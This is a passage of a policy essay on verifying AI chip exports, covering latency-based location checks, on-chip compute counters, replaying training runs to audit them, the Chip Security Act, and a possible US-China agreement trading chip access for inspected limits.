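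Between inspections, a chip could prove its rough location by answering messages. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight.

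A smuggler can slow an answer down but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one near Singapore. A late answer might result from smuggling or from a congested network, so it justifies a visit but does not prove that the chip was smuggled. Near a border, the server must also be very close to the chip. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer arrived in less than about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign it.

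Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough to verify chips' locations and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support the check. A skilled laboratory might extract a chip's key and use it on another computer in a permitted country, but doing this for thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A larger weakness is that the check does not show who is using a chip. The chips in a Malaysian data centre could all pass while a company in Shenzhen used them to train a model.

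### Proving what a chip computes

Outsiders can infer some of what a data centre is doing from its electricity use and network traffic. In one set of tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who were.

A more direct method would count operations inside the chip. The H100 already has performance counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposal would add up to 10,000 security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Each block would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out.

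The extra silicon is cheap, but Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the chips and another four years before they are common enough to matter. Counting from April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but the owners of millions of existing chips would still have to replace them.

A count shows how much a chip has computed but not for what purpose. To prove the purpose, a developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector would choose an interval, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start and check that this produced the next copy. Rerunning 1 per cent of a 10²⁶-operation run would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. Developers would also have to let the inspector handle their most valuable secrets, so one proposal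 is to rerun the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A swing state such as Singapore could host the cluster.

Replaying a declared run does not reveal an undeclared one. To detect undeclared runs, inspectors would have to compare the operations in all declared work with the total that the registered chips had performed, which requires reliable counters. Until those exist, the best substitute is a combination of registries, power records and surprise visits.

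### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, mainly to catch smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. If the defence bill becomes law this month with that deadline intact, the requirement would start by December 2027.

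The mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, written statements by companies and location signals as options. A written statement is little better than the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, which could give owners time to move chips before an audit. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not require it, because the 95 per cent chance calculated above depends on the owner not knowing which chips the inspector will ask for, or when.

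The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it is hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible after its announcement on 30 November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

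The committee's text would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already moved to China. It would also create a tracking system run by one government, which is useful for enforcing an embargo but a poor starting point for a treaty.

### Access in return for verified limits

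Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and Salib's proposed deal would both give China more computing power in an exchange that also requires China and the United States to accept limits. A modest version could start with the measures that are ready. The two countries would each register their large clusters, including those built with Huawei's chips, and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Each would admit inspectors and pause a run if the model failed an agreed safety test. The exporting countries would deliver chips to China in instalments and stop if inspectors found a serious breach.

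Like Belfield's plan, this would bind American developers and make access depend on conduct. China would gain chips and some knowledge of what American laboratories were building. The United States would learn more about Chinese training runs than it can from customs statistics, and could make its own developers more cautious without letting China overtake them.

Beijing has good reason to distrust checks that Americans design. Its regulator had already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20. Ansari considers a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture a greater threat from governments than tampering with individual chips, because the weakness would be in every chip. In a deal of this kind, the United States and its partners would be best placed to insert one. If the designs for the security hardware were open, Chinese engineers could look for flaws in them and cut open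 randomly chosen chips to check that the factory had followed them.

A feature that reports a chip's location is easier to accept than one that lets a foreign government switch the chip off. Nuclear inspectors, similarly, can report a violation but cannot shut down a reactor remotely. An agreement that relied on registries and visits would avoid the most contentious features, though inspectors would see less.

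American leverage is also likely to shrink. An offer of a million H100s a year would more than double the supply from Huawei, whose 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If Huawei's output doubled annually, it would reach the equivalent of about 7 million by 2029, and the same offer would add only 14 per cent. Memory shortages may give Washington more time, but the offer could still lose much of its value before reliable counters are widespread in the 2030s.

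Tighter controls might not preserve the leverage. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry, while lax ones encourage evasion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Faisal describes it, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A president could then no longer offer the best chips without new legislation. But if Congress approved a deal, Beijing would have more reason to believe that the next president would keep it.

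The hardest condition for Washington would be accepting inspections in the United States. The Trump administration has resisted both domestic limits and global governance of AI, and its objections are practical as well as ideological. An inspector with enough access to verify a training run might learn how to copy it, and some American data centres are used for military work.

The United States has accepted intrusive inspection before. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, partly to assure Japan and West Germany that the non-proliferation treaty would not put their industries at a disadvantage. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years monitoring the gates of a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, where they could check what left without touring the workshops. Inspectors could similarly count the chips entering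 and leaving a data centre, but this would not show them what the chips computed.

Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills in the defence package, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". The Chip Security Act would not require the same information about chips that stay, but China would presumably ask for it, since American data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.
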